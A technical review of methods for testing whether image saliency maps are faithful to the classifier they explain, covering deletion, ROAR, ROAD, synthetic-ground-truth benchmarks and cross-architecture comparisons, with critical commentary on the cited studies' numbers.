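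A method's infidelity depends on which changes the tester makes to the image. In the car example, Integrated Gradients gives the scores (½, ½, 0) and occlusion gives (0, 0, 0). If the tester removes the whole picture, the class score falls by 1. Integrated Gradients predicts this drop exactly, so its infidelity is 0, while occlusion predicts no drop and has an infidelity of 1. If the tester removes one randomly chosen part, the class score never falls. Occlusion then has an infidelity of 0, and Integrated Gradients has an infidelity of about 0.17.

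*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* proves which maps are optimal for several kinds of change to the image. For very small changes, the best possible map approaches the gradient. If the change replaces the image with a baseline, any map that satisfies completeness is optimal. Occlusion gives the best map when inputs are removed one at a time, and the Shapley value does when random sets are removed with suitable probabilities. The tester's choice of change therefore largely determines which method scores best.

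Faithfulness correlation, which *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines, takes random sets S of a fixed number of pixels and calculates

correlation between f(x) − f(x without S) and Σ φᵢ over the pixels i in S

A high correlation means that the class score falls most when the removed pixels have the highest total in the map. For sets of two parts in the car example, the Integrated Gradients map has a correlation of exactly 1. Removing both headlights lowers the class score by 1, and their values in the map add up to 1. Removing one headlight and the sky doesn't change the class score, and their values add up to ½. Multiplying the whole map by ten would leave the correlation at 1 but make the map's infidelity much worse. For sets of one part, the correlation is undefined because removing a single part never lowers the class score. A real picture has far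 too many sets to try, so the correlation can only be estimated from a random sample.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity and two measures from research on text, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. Sufficiency is good if the marked part alone keeps the class score high, and comprehensiveness is good if removing the marked part lowers the score. For example, if either of a car's headlights is enough to keep the score high, an explanation that marks only one of them is perfectly sufficient but not at all comprehensive.

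Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measures test different claims about the model, and that testers should choose the one that fits the explanation's purpose. An engineer who wants to know whether a hospital marker alone can trigger a diagnosis needs a test of sufficiency. The engineer has to remove the marker to find out whether the model would still make the diagnosis without it.

### Lost evidence or damage?

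Even a tester who has chosen the right claim to test can't be sure whether removing parts of an image lowers the classifier's confidence because evidence is missing or because an image with holes looks unlike the training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how much accuracy falls when pixels are removed at random. They replaced 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held enough evidence to classify most of the photographs, but the original network could no longer use it.

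A map can thus get a good deletion score by marking pixels whose removal quickly damages the picture. When Hooker and colleagues removed the marked pixels without retraining the classifier, Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation maps all seemed to work because accuracy fell quickly, but it also fell quickly when they removed random pixels.

### Retraining after removal

Their remedy is ROAR, short for remove and retrain:

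1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. In every picture, replace the highest-scoring t% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. Lower accuracy means a better map.

The researchers tested 18 versions of the attribution methods on ImageNet and on photographs of food and birds. They created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels, and mostly did worse. SmoothGrad didn't improve them, but two of its variants did far better than random. One averages the squares of the noisy maps, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

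These results show that many maps miss the pixels with the most information about the label. They don't necessarily show that the maps are unfaithful, because the retrained network may use different evidence from the original. For the network that recognises wolves by the snow, a faithful map marks the snow, and ROAR removes it. The retrained network learns to recognise the animal instead, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model and that redundant evidence can hide a drop in accuracy. They expect the drop to appear once enough pixels are removed.

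They checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with the label "positive" if z > 0

Only four of the 16 inputs contain the signal z, because only the first four entries of the vector a are nonzero. All 16 contain the shared noise η. The researchers removed the twelve uninformative inputs first, which they considered the worst possible ranking. The accuracy of a linear model soon fell if the model was not retrained, but with retraining it held until informative inputs were removed too. The researchers counted this as a success for ROAR.

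That result correctly identifies which inputs contain the signal, but not which inputs the original model used. A linear model can use the twelve other inputs to estimate the noise and subtract it, so removing them makes its prediction worse. A faithful map of that model should therefore give them some credit. ROAR measures the information in the data, while deletion measures how the original network responds, including any damage caused by the removal.

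### The shape of the hole

Another problem with retraining is that the new network can learn from the holes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) describes a task in which the label is the side of the picture that contains an object. A good map marks the object, and ROAR blanks it out. The new network can then classify every picture correctly from the side the hole is on, so the good map gets the worst possible score.

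The researchers express this with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the shape of the removed area and x′ the altered picture. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second term is the information in the shape of the hole. The third term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the fill colour makes the hole obvious. With two equally common classes in the example above, the remaining pixels contain 0 bits and the hole contains 1 bit, which is all the information in the label. Rong and colleagues also found significant leaks of this kind for popular attribution methods on real pictures.

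An alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), is meant to make the removed region hard to detect. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which is called noisy linear imputation. The filled picture looks more like an ordinary one, so ROAD can use the original network without retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%. ROAD also ranked variants of Integrated Gradients consistently whether the most or the least relevant pixels were removed first, while the earlier procedure's ranking depended on the order. However, the fill is only an approximation. If a map marks a whole animal, averaging the surroundings replaces it with a smooth patch of a kind that few training photographs contain.

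Both ROAR and ROAD also favour blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) first used ROAR on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, to compare two ways of choosing which pixels to remove without using the network. One removes random single pixels and the other removes one random rectangle.

| Share of the picture removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
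|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

The rectangle gets a much better ROAR score than the scattered pixels, although neither choice is based on any information about the network. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a new network can compensate for scattered gaps much more easily than for a single large gap.

Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of several attribution methods, along with those of a random and an edge-detecting control. A Gaussian filter lowered accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. A filter that spreads the highest scores to neighbouring pixels lowered it in 74 and 76. An earlier paper, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), had reported the same tendency. Its method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on ROAR, but performed similarly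 after the researchers smoothed its maps.

Song and colleagues prove that blurring a saliency map can't add information about the network, since it uses only the map. But blurring might still make the map's ranking of pixels more accurate by removing noise. Reversing a completely wrong ranking would likewise correct it without adding information. The comparison of random pixels with a random rectangle is therefore the stronger evidence. It also casts doubt on part of Hooker and colleagues' ranking of methods, because they noticed that their two winning variants tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

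### Hiding patches from a transformer

Transformers allow a tester to remove a patch without painting over it. Each attention weight comes from a matching score s between two tokens. Attention masking sets the scores of removed patches to minus infinity, so that their weights become zero:

weight of patch j = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ), with k running over the remaining patches

The remaining attention weights still add up to 1, and the network computes its prediction as if the patch didn't exist, so no fill colour is needed. The method works only for transformers, and a network trained only on complete pictures may still respond oddly when most patches are missing.

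In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared attention masking with three fill colours on breast MRI scans. Their transformer classifies scans of single breasts as no lesion, benign or malignant. It processes each scan slice by slice and then combines the slices. The dataset has 1,022 scans, including 116 test cases. The "black" and "white" fills were values outside the range of any test scan, and the third fill, "minimum", was the lowest value in the scan being masked.

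The table gives the deletion scores (lower is better) for a random order and four attribution methods. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM weight the attention matrices by the gradient of the class score. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies each cell of a feature map by its own gradient instead of by the average gradient over the map.

| Method | Black | White | Minimum | Attention masking |
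|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM's lead over random | 0.008 | 0.077 | 0.153 | 0.176 |

With black masking, Grad-CAM appears hardly better than chance. With attention masking, its lead over a random order is 22 times as large, although the network, the scans and the maps are the same. Most of the difference comes from the random order, whose score rises from 0.355 to 0.512, while Grad-CAM's score barely changes. Black patches apparently disrupt the network so much that the order of removal makes little difference. A network that gave the same answer to every scan would score about 0.33 on this three-class average, and all the scores in the black column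 are close to that.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on what replaces the removed parts of the image. Their figures support this only in part. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout lead in every column. They swap places between columns, but the differences are at most 0.010 and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Their distance from the random order changes much more clearly.

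The researchers regard attention masking as the most principled option, partly because it separates the methods better. However, a larger gap doesn't prove that a test is more accurate. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, so removing patches in the order they give tends to remove connected areas, while a random order scatters the missing patches. Judging by Song and colleagues' results with rectangles, this difference alone could account for some of the 0.176. A control that removes a random connected block would show how much.

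The study also examined whether it is fair to compare maps for one class with class-agnostic maps, which are the same for every class, such as attention rollout's. The researchers made a class-agnostic version of each gradient-based method by averaging its maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. All the scores below come from attention masking.

| Method | Deletion, class-specific | Deletion, class-agnostic | Insertion, class-specific | Insertion, class-agnostic |
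|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 | – | 0.565 |
| Attention in the last layer | – | 0.407 | – | 0.562 |

Without information about which class to explain, Grad-CAM loses most of its advantage and falls behind plain attention rollout, so part of its lead seems to come from that information. This helps a user who wants to know why the network chose "malignant", but it does little to show whether gradients locate the evidence better than attention does. The averaging may also harm some methods more than others, and the researchers don't claim it is the best way to make a map class-agnostic.

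The study covers one task and one transformer, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues rightly argue that a map should be faithful to a weak model too, but the size of the gaps may not carry over to better models, because a network that is often unsure has less confidence to lose. The paper also gives the GMAR method two deletion scores, 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another, for what seems to be the same test.

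### How reliable are the tests themselves?

No one can check a faithfulness score against the correct map of an ordinary network. Psychologists have a similar problem with personality tests, since they can't observe the trait directly, and they check at least whether the results are consistent. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied this approach to tests that remove pixels. They treated each picture as an examiner who ranks the attribution methods, and measured how well the examiners agree with Krippendorff's alpha:

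α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means that every picture gives the same ranking, and an α of 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

The experiment used one convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and an edge detector as a control. The main measure removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, most relevant first, and averaged the drop in confidence. Its α reached 0.48 at best, partly because the edge detector ranked low fairly consistently. Without it, the highest α was 0.37. A version of faithfulness correlation that removes one pixel at a time reached only 0.18.

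Low agreement doesn't always mean that the test is unreliable. If different methods really are best for different pictures, even a perfect test would have a low α. The other results are harder to reconcile with a reliable test. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels first, the ranking of the methods was reversed, and the edge detector was among the best. It gives low scores to large, evenly coloured areas, and filling these with the average colour removes little information. The one-pixel correlation also agreed poorly with the average drop in confidence, with rank correlations between 0.00 and 0.34. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one model, so they present all these results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

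*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) applied the same check to a different kind of measure, which rewards a map for placing its scores on the right photographs in a mosaic. For ResNet-50, α was 0.88 with easily distinguished classes and 0.71 with all the ImageNet classes. For the smaller network VGG-11, it stayed below 0.6. A measure can therefore be consistent, at least for some networks, but that doesn't make it valid. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method that marks a single pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect score on this measure.

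A more demanding check includes maps that don't depend on the network. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues tested nine attribution methods alongside random noise, an edge filter and a blob in the centre of the picture, using 2,000 pictures each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. None of the six faithfulness measures consistently ranked all three dummy maps low. The deletion test, for example, ranked random noise well on ResNet-50, presumably because scattered black pixels do so much damage. The blob is a less convincing control, since photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so the blob may well cover pixels the network relies on.

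Stassin and colleagues also compared black, white and two kinds of random fill. When the deletion test removed single pixels, the rankings of the methods under different fills sometimes had a rank correlation below 0.2. The rankings were much more consistent when the test removed square patches, with correlations above 0.85. They recommend testing with several fills, which would have exposed the problem with black masking in the breast MRI study with little extra effort.

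Researchers still use these tests but acknowledge their faults. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports deletion and insertion scores for a new attribution method but calls them imperfect, because the network has never seen pictures altered in this way. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treat the scores only as supporting evidence, because the choice of fill, regions and removal order can change the result. *ConEx* (2026) adds a test on bird pictures from which the experimenter can remove a whole part, such as the beak or the tail, instead of blacking out pixels.

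## What do tests with known answers and large comparisons show?

Cutting a part out of a photograph damages the image, but researchers can redraw an artificial image without that part. Several groups have used artificial images to build tests in which they know, at least roughly, which region a network relies on.

### Mosaics and planted shapes

The quickest way to get a known answer is to combine photographs into a mosaic, as Anani and colleagues and Fresz and colleagues did. The map for "dog" should then highlight the photograph of the dog. But if another photograph in the mosaic has a dog in the background, a faithful map may mark that dog too and be penalized for it. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, also object that mosaics test where a map's scores fall but not how large they are.

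In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) choose the rules that they train networks to follow. Each image in their benchmark, SMERF, is 64 by 64 pixels and can show a letter (A or B), a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4), all white and placed at random on a black background. Any of these can be missing, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of image. One rule is "answer 1 if both boxes are present". A harder rule is "if the large box is present, the small box decides; otherwise the letter decides".

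A small convolutional network learned each rule almost perfectly, which the researchers confirmed with new images of every kind. They could also compare images that differed in one object only and see whether the prediction changed. They then measured how much of each map fell on the objects that mattered:

share = (sum of scores on the relevant objects) / (sum of all scores)

A map succeeds if the share is above 0.5. Under two simple rules, in which one object determines the class, most methods succeeded on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and its predecessor deconvolution did not. The better methods scored lower when the image contained irrelevant objects, although the rule was the same. Under five complex rules, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT only just reached 0.5 on average, and Grad-CAM fell further. The Integrated Gradients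 maps highlighted almost every object under every rule, so nobody could have worked out the rule from them.

The black background probably helped some of the methods. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always gives black pixels a score of zero, so all of its attribution falls on the white objects. The plain gradient doesn't have this advantage. Near-perfect accuracy is also a slightly weaker check on the network than it seems. It shows that an irrelevant object doesn't change the label, but the object may still change the class score that the maps explain.

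Zhou and colleagues published a similar test in the same year. They altered images so that one artificial feature, such as a watermark, had a known effect on the prediction. Kim and colleagues note that the test covers only networks that rely on a single feature.

### Taking birds apart

FunnyBirds is a collection of computer-drawn birds that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe and build on. Each bird has a beak, an eye, feet, a tail, wings and a body, and a particular combination of parts defines each of its 50 classes. The importance of a part comes from the network itself:

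importance of a part = f(x) − f(x without the part)

The software redraws the background behind the missing part. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a tail doesn't produce an unfamiliar kind of image. If the network has learned to ignore tails, the correct score for the tail is zero, even if the tail helps to define the class.

This is still a form of occlusion, but it doesn't damage the image. If either the beak or the wings alone would be enough for the network to classify the bird, removing just one of them changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. A map that gives each of them half the credit then loses points, even though that is a reasonable answer.

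Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reduced the birds to white silhouettes on black. This made some classes identical, and 47 were left. They trained a ResNet-50 on these images and compared six methods with the importance of the parts, using three measures. Similarity adds up the smaller of the two values at every pixel, the map's score e or the correct importance g:

similarity = Σ min(eᵢ, gᵢ)

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how reliably relevant pixels score higher than randomly chosen ones. It is 1 for a perfect map and 0.5 for chance performance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is high when a map assigns almost no saliency to relevant pixels, so lower is better.

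| Method | Similarity | AUC | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME ranks last by similarity and first by both other measures. The researchers explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first cut the picture into segments, which separates the bird from the background, but then divide the credit badly among the parts of the bird. Similarity scores also vary widely from map to map. For the three methods with the highest similarity, the standard deviation is about 0.43. The maximum possible for scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.38 is about 0.49, so many of these maps must have been either nearly right or nearly worthless.

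The paper's test on tables of numbers shows how much the definition of the correct answer matters. The researchers lower one input by a hundredth of its range and record the change in the output. The gradient reaches a similarity of 0.98 to these changes, compared with 0.64 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for LIME. But the gradient was bound to do well, because it is defined by the effect of a tiny change, and a step of one hundredth is almost that small.

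### Do results on toy images carry over to photographs?

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs of baseball stadiums behind the letters and boxes. Scores were lower overall and still dropped from the simple rules to the complex ones. For the worst kind of image, every method scored far below 0.5 even under the simple rules. The researchers therefore regard performance on SMERF as a rough upper limit on how well a method will do in practice. The stadium pictures are only a step towards real photographs, though, because the network still detects planted shapes.

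The ranking of the methods is less consistent across tests. Guided Backpropagation was among the weakest methods in SMERF, but it looks much better on photographs from ImageNet and a collection of cats and dogs. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) found that its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the annotated region in 84% of cases on ResNet-50, compared with 77% for Integrated Gradients. They also recomputed each map for a different, randomly chosen class. The two Guided Backpropagation maps had an average SSIM of 0.98, so they hardly depended on the class they were supposed to explain.

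These photographs usually have one main object, so a method that outlines whatever is in the image will tend to highlight it. SMERF's toy images are more informative here because they add irrelevant objects, which such a method would also outline.

### How localisation scores work

For ordinary photographs, researchers usually compare the map with a region annotation R. The resulting localisation scores measure plausibility, and three are common.

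The pointing game counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel lies inside R. Its score is the share of pictures with a hit.

Intersection over union (IoU) first selects a set T of top-scoring pixels, often as many as R contains:

IoU = |T ∩ R| / |T ∪ R|

A common threshold for success is an IoU of 0.5, which is strict for small regions. If a map marks SMERF's 4×4 box one pixel too low and one pixel too far right, 9 of the 16 pixels match and the IoU is 9/23, or 0.39. IoU also ignores how the scores vary within T and what the scores are outside it. For this reason, Kim and colleagues adopted the share of attribution as their main measure.

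The energy-based pointing game (EPG) generalises that share to any annotation. It is the fraction of the positive attribution that lies inside R:

EPG = Σ max(sᵢ, 0) over pixels i in R / Σ max(sᵢ, 0) over all pixels

Here sᵢ is the score of pixel i.

All three scores depend on the size of the annotation. If a box covers 80% of the picture, a uniform map has an EPG of 0.8, and a randomly chosen pixel is a hit with probability 0.8. A map that marks only the wall behind a dog gets a perfect EPG of 1 if the marked area is inside the box. The table shows the scores of an uninformative map. For IoU, T is a random set of pixels of the same size as R.

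| Annotation | Share of the picture | Pointing game or EPG | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box in this example | 80% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Average ImageNet-S box | 59% | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Average ImageNet-S outline | 18% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Large box in SMERF | 2.4% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With the 80% box, random pixels even pass the usual IoU threshold. ImageNet-S is a version of ImageNet with exact outlines of the objects. The figures for ImageNet-S come from a large comparison published in August 2026.

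### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) applied 13 attribution methods to eight networks trained on ImageNet, using the same pictures and settings for every measure. ResNet-50 is the only purely convolutional network. ViT-B/16 is a standard transformer, in which every image patch can use information from every other. Swin-B restricts attention to small windows, PVT-v2 reduces the number of patches each patch can use information from, and MaxViT-S combines local blocks with a coarse grid over the whole picture. MobileViT-v2 mixes convolutions with attention. The two EfficientViT networks use linear attention, which takes less computation but still connects all parts of the picture. Attention rollout and AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers, could run only on ViT-B/16.

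The researchers scored localisation with the pointing game on boxes and with EPG on exact outlines. They took absolute values first, so their EPG also counts evidence against the class. The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Network | Grad-CAM, box | VarGrad, box | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
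| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Chance | about 0.6 | about 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Box scores clearly overstate Grad-CAM's accuracy. It scores perfectly on three networks, yet its maps put only 51% to 60% of their attribution on the object. Its maps often have only 7 by 7 cells, and a broad blob near the middle of the picture will nearly always peak inside a large central box.

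The paper also attributes Grad-CAM's apparent dominance largely to the box metric, but the table supports this only in part. VarGrad leads on the same three networks by either score, and Grad-CAM keeps its lead on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-S. The only lead that becomes a tie is on MobileViT-v2. The fall from 1.00 to about 0.5 also reflects two changes, because EPG on outlines replaces both the box and the single highest pixel.

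Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT by both scores. With the B2 version, its peak falls inside the box slightly less often than a random pixel would. Nishankar and colleagues suspect that EfficientViT's linear attention is the cause. In 20 pictures, they found that the strength of the last layer's features varied much less across the picture than in Swin-B, so Grad-CAM has little information about where the object is. The networks also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of size from that of attention.

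To measure how well rankings carry over from one network to another, they ranked the methods on each network and correlated the rankings. The correlation between two networks' rankings averaged 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17. A good score on a convolutional network is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on a transformer.

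The true agreement may be somewhat higher, because rankings are partly accidental when scores are close. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 applicable methods score between 0.92 and 0.98 in the pointing game. The number of pictures is also in doubt. The paper gives it as 1,000, but for the last five networks in the table, 53 of the 55 pointing-game scores are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 pictures. If there were only 50, a score of 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.06, and chance could explain many of the small gaps in the table, though not the large ones.

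### A few pictures can dominate an average

The same study measured max-sensitivity, the largest change in a saliency map across slightly altered copies of an image. The table shows average max-sensitivity for some of the methods and networks.

| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | VarGrad | SmoothGrad | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.94 | 17.18 | 16.41 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
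| Swin-B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 73.49 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 1.70 | 1.68 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that gives every position in a feature map its own weight. It was the most stable method on ResNet-50, at 0.19, and the least stable on ViT-B/16, at 17.18. Both figures come from a single random seed, and the ViT-B/16 figure is high largely because of a few pictures. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the measurement on 100 pictures, the average for ViT-B/16 was 18.1 but the median was only 2.03. One picture, with a value of 523, accounted for roughly a third of the average. For 12 pictures, the method produced a constant map.

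The median on ResNet-50 was 0.19, so maps of a typical picture are about 11 times less stable on the transformer. That difference is still large, but much smaller than the factor of 91 between the averages.

The researchers trace the problem to the formula for the weights. If f″ and f‴ are the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to one position in a feature map, and S is the sum of the values in that map, then

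weight = f″ / (2f″ + S × f‴)

When the two terms in the denominator nearly cancel, the weight becomes very large. Grad-CAM averages first derivatives, so it has no denominator that can approach zero. The researchers argue that such cancellations are more likely when attention connects all the patches, and the equal stability of the two methods on Swin-B fits this explanation.

Even Grad-CAM's figure depends on the software implementation. On ViT-B/16, it was 1.94 in the main experiment and 0.27 in the repetition, which used a different implementation.

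Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, with a max-sensitivity of 0.09. But its highest pixel fell inside the box in 64% of the images, hardly more often than chance, because its maps are nearly flat.

### Two other comparisons

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, compared 11 methods on ResNet-50, a standard transformer and CLIP. The researchers used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images, and averaged each method's rank over six measures. SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on the transformer and occlusion on CLIP. CLIP and the transformer have similar architectures, so the researchers conclude that the kind of training matters as well as the architecture.

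The ranks in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* are unreliable. Its main table and supplement give different average ranks for ImageNet. For example, Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 has an average rank of 2.67 in one and 4.50 in the other. Two of the six measures should also give different values, because one tracks the network's confidence and the other tracks whether it still predicts the right class. But the supplement lists the same values for both in all 33 ImageNet rows, so the average counts one result twice. On two of the medical datasets, the ResNet-50 assigned nearly every test image to the same class.

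The individual scores are more useful. These are some of the ImageNet results for ResNet-50. Guided Integrated Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that chooses its path from the baseline step by step.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.575 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.773 |
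| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 | 0.350 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.363 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| Gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.477 |

A max-sensitivity of exactly zero would mean that the occlusion maps never changed. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the zero to the fixed positions of the sliding square, but the positions are also fixed on the transformer, where the value is 0.467. Nishankar and colleagues measured 0.94 for occlusion on ResNet-50. The zero is therefore more likely due to a measurement fault than to the method itself.

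In November 2026, Kavak and Wachinger compared 15 methods on nine measures, using ResNet-50 and PVT-v2 with photographs from ImageNet, the pet collection and a collection of flowers. They didn't measure stability. Their own method, Expected Gaussian Integrated Gradients, came first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two. It replaces the black baseline with random noise images and averages the maps from 16 of them, which takes 16 times as much computation as ordinary Integrated Gradients. But on the deletion test, one noise image gives most of the benefit. The score improved from 0.264 to 0.127 with one image and to 0.090 with 16.

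Part of this gain may come from the deletion test. The test replaces removed pixels with the dataset's average colour, which for ImageNet is close to medium grey, and the noise pictures also average to medium grey. The test therefore makes nearly the same comparison as the new method, while ordinary Integrated Gradients compares the picture with black. Testing a plain grey baseline, which is not among the 15 methods, would show how much of the gain comes from this similarity.

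### Where the comparisons agree

Two of the studies used the pointing game with ImageNet bounding boxes on the same two kinds of network, but they used different images and treated negative scores differently.

| Method | ResNet-50, Nishankar and colleagues | PVT-v2, Nishankar and colleagues | ResNet-50, Kavak and Wachinger | PVT-v2, Kavak and Wachinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
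| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

Both found that these methods localise worse on the transformer than on ResNet-50. Their figures are almost the same for the transformer but differ for ResNet-50, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Averaging also helped in both studies. SmoothGrad had a better pointing-game score than the plain gradient on all eight networks in the August study, and better insertion and deletion scores on all three networks in the workshop paper. But it brought no improvement in Hooker and colleagues' retraining tests.

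Grad-CAM works well on ResNet-50 and standard transformers for finding the main object or restoring the class score quickly. It had the best insertion score on both in the workshop paper, and high pointing-game scores on both in the August study. The EfficientViT results show that it needs to be tested separately on an unfamiliar architecture.

### Why the measures conflict

Some results conflict because the measures test different things. In the workshop paper's ResNet-50 results, Grad-CAM has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. Its coarse maps restore a large connected piece of the object early, which is enough for the network to recognise it, but they don't identify the pixels whose removal harms the prediction most. *Making Sense of Dependence* reported the same pattern for spread-out maps in general. Guided Backpropagation can likewise find objects well but explain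 the choice of class badly, because finding the object requires no information about the class.

Other conflicts come from differences in settings, even when researchers use the same tools. Nishankar and colleagues ran Quantus, an open-source toolkit with standard code for dozens of such measures, and Kavak and Wachinger matched their own code to it. The two studies still reached different conclusions about faithfulness correlation. In the August study, every average lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). In the November study, the averages ranged from about −0.01 to 0.21.

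The August study removed 224 values at a time, less than half a percent of the picture, which hardly affects most predictions. It also made every pixel's score positive, so pixels that count against the class added to the predicted drop in the class score, although removing them would raise it. Kavak and Wachinger removed 5% of the values at a time and kept the signs. Even with these changes, only their own method exceeded 0.08.

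The workshop paper rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before measuring infidelity, which depends on both the size and the sign of the scores. Its infidelity values are nearly the same for all methods, between 0.075 and 0.090 on ResNet-50. Kowsar and colleagues interpret this as evidence that methods differ mainly in stability. But the rescaling may have removed the differences in size and sign that would have distinguished the methods.

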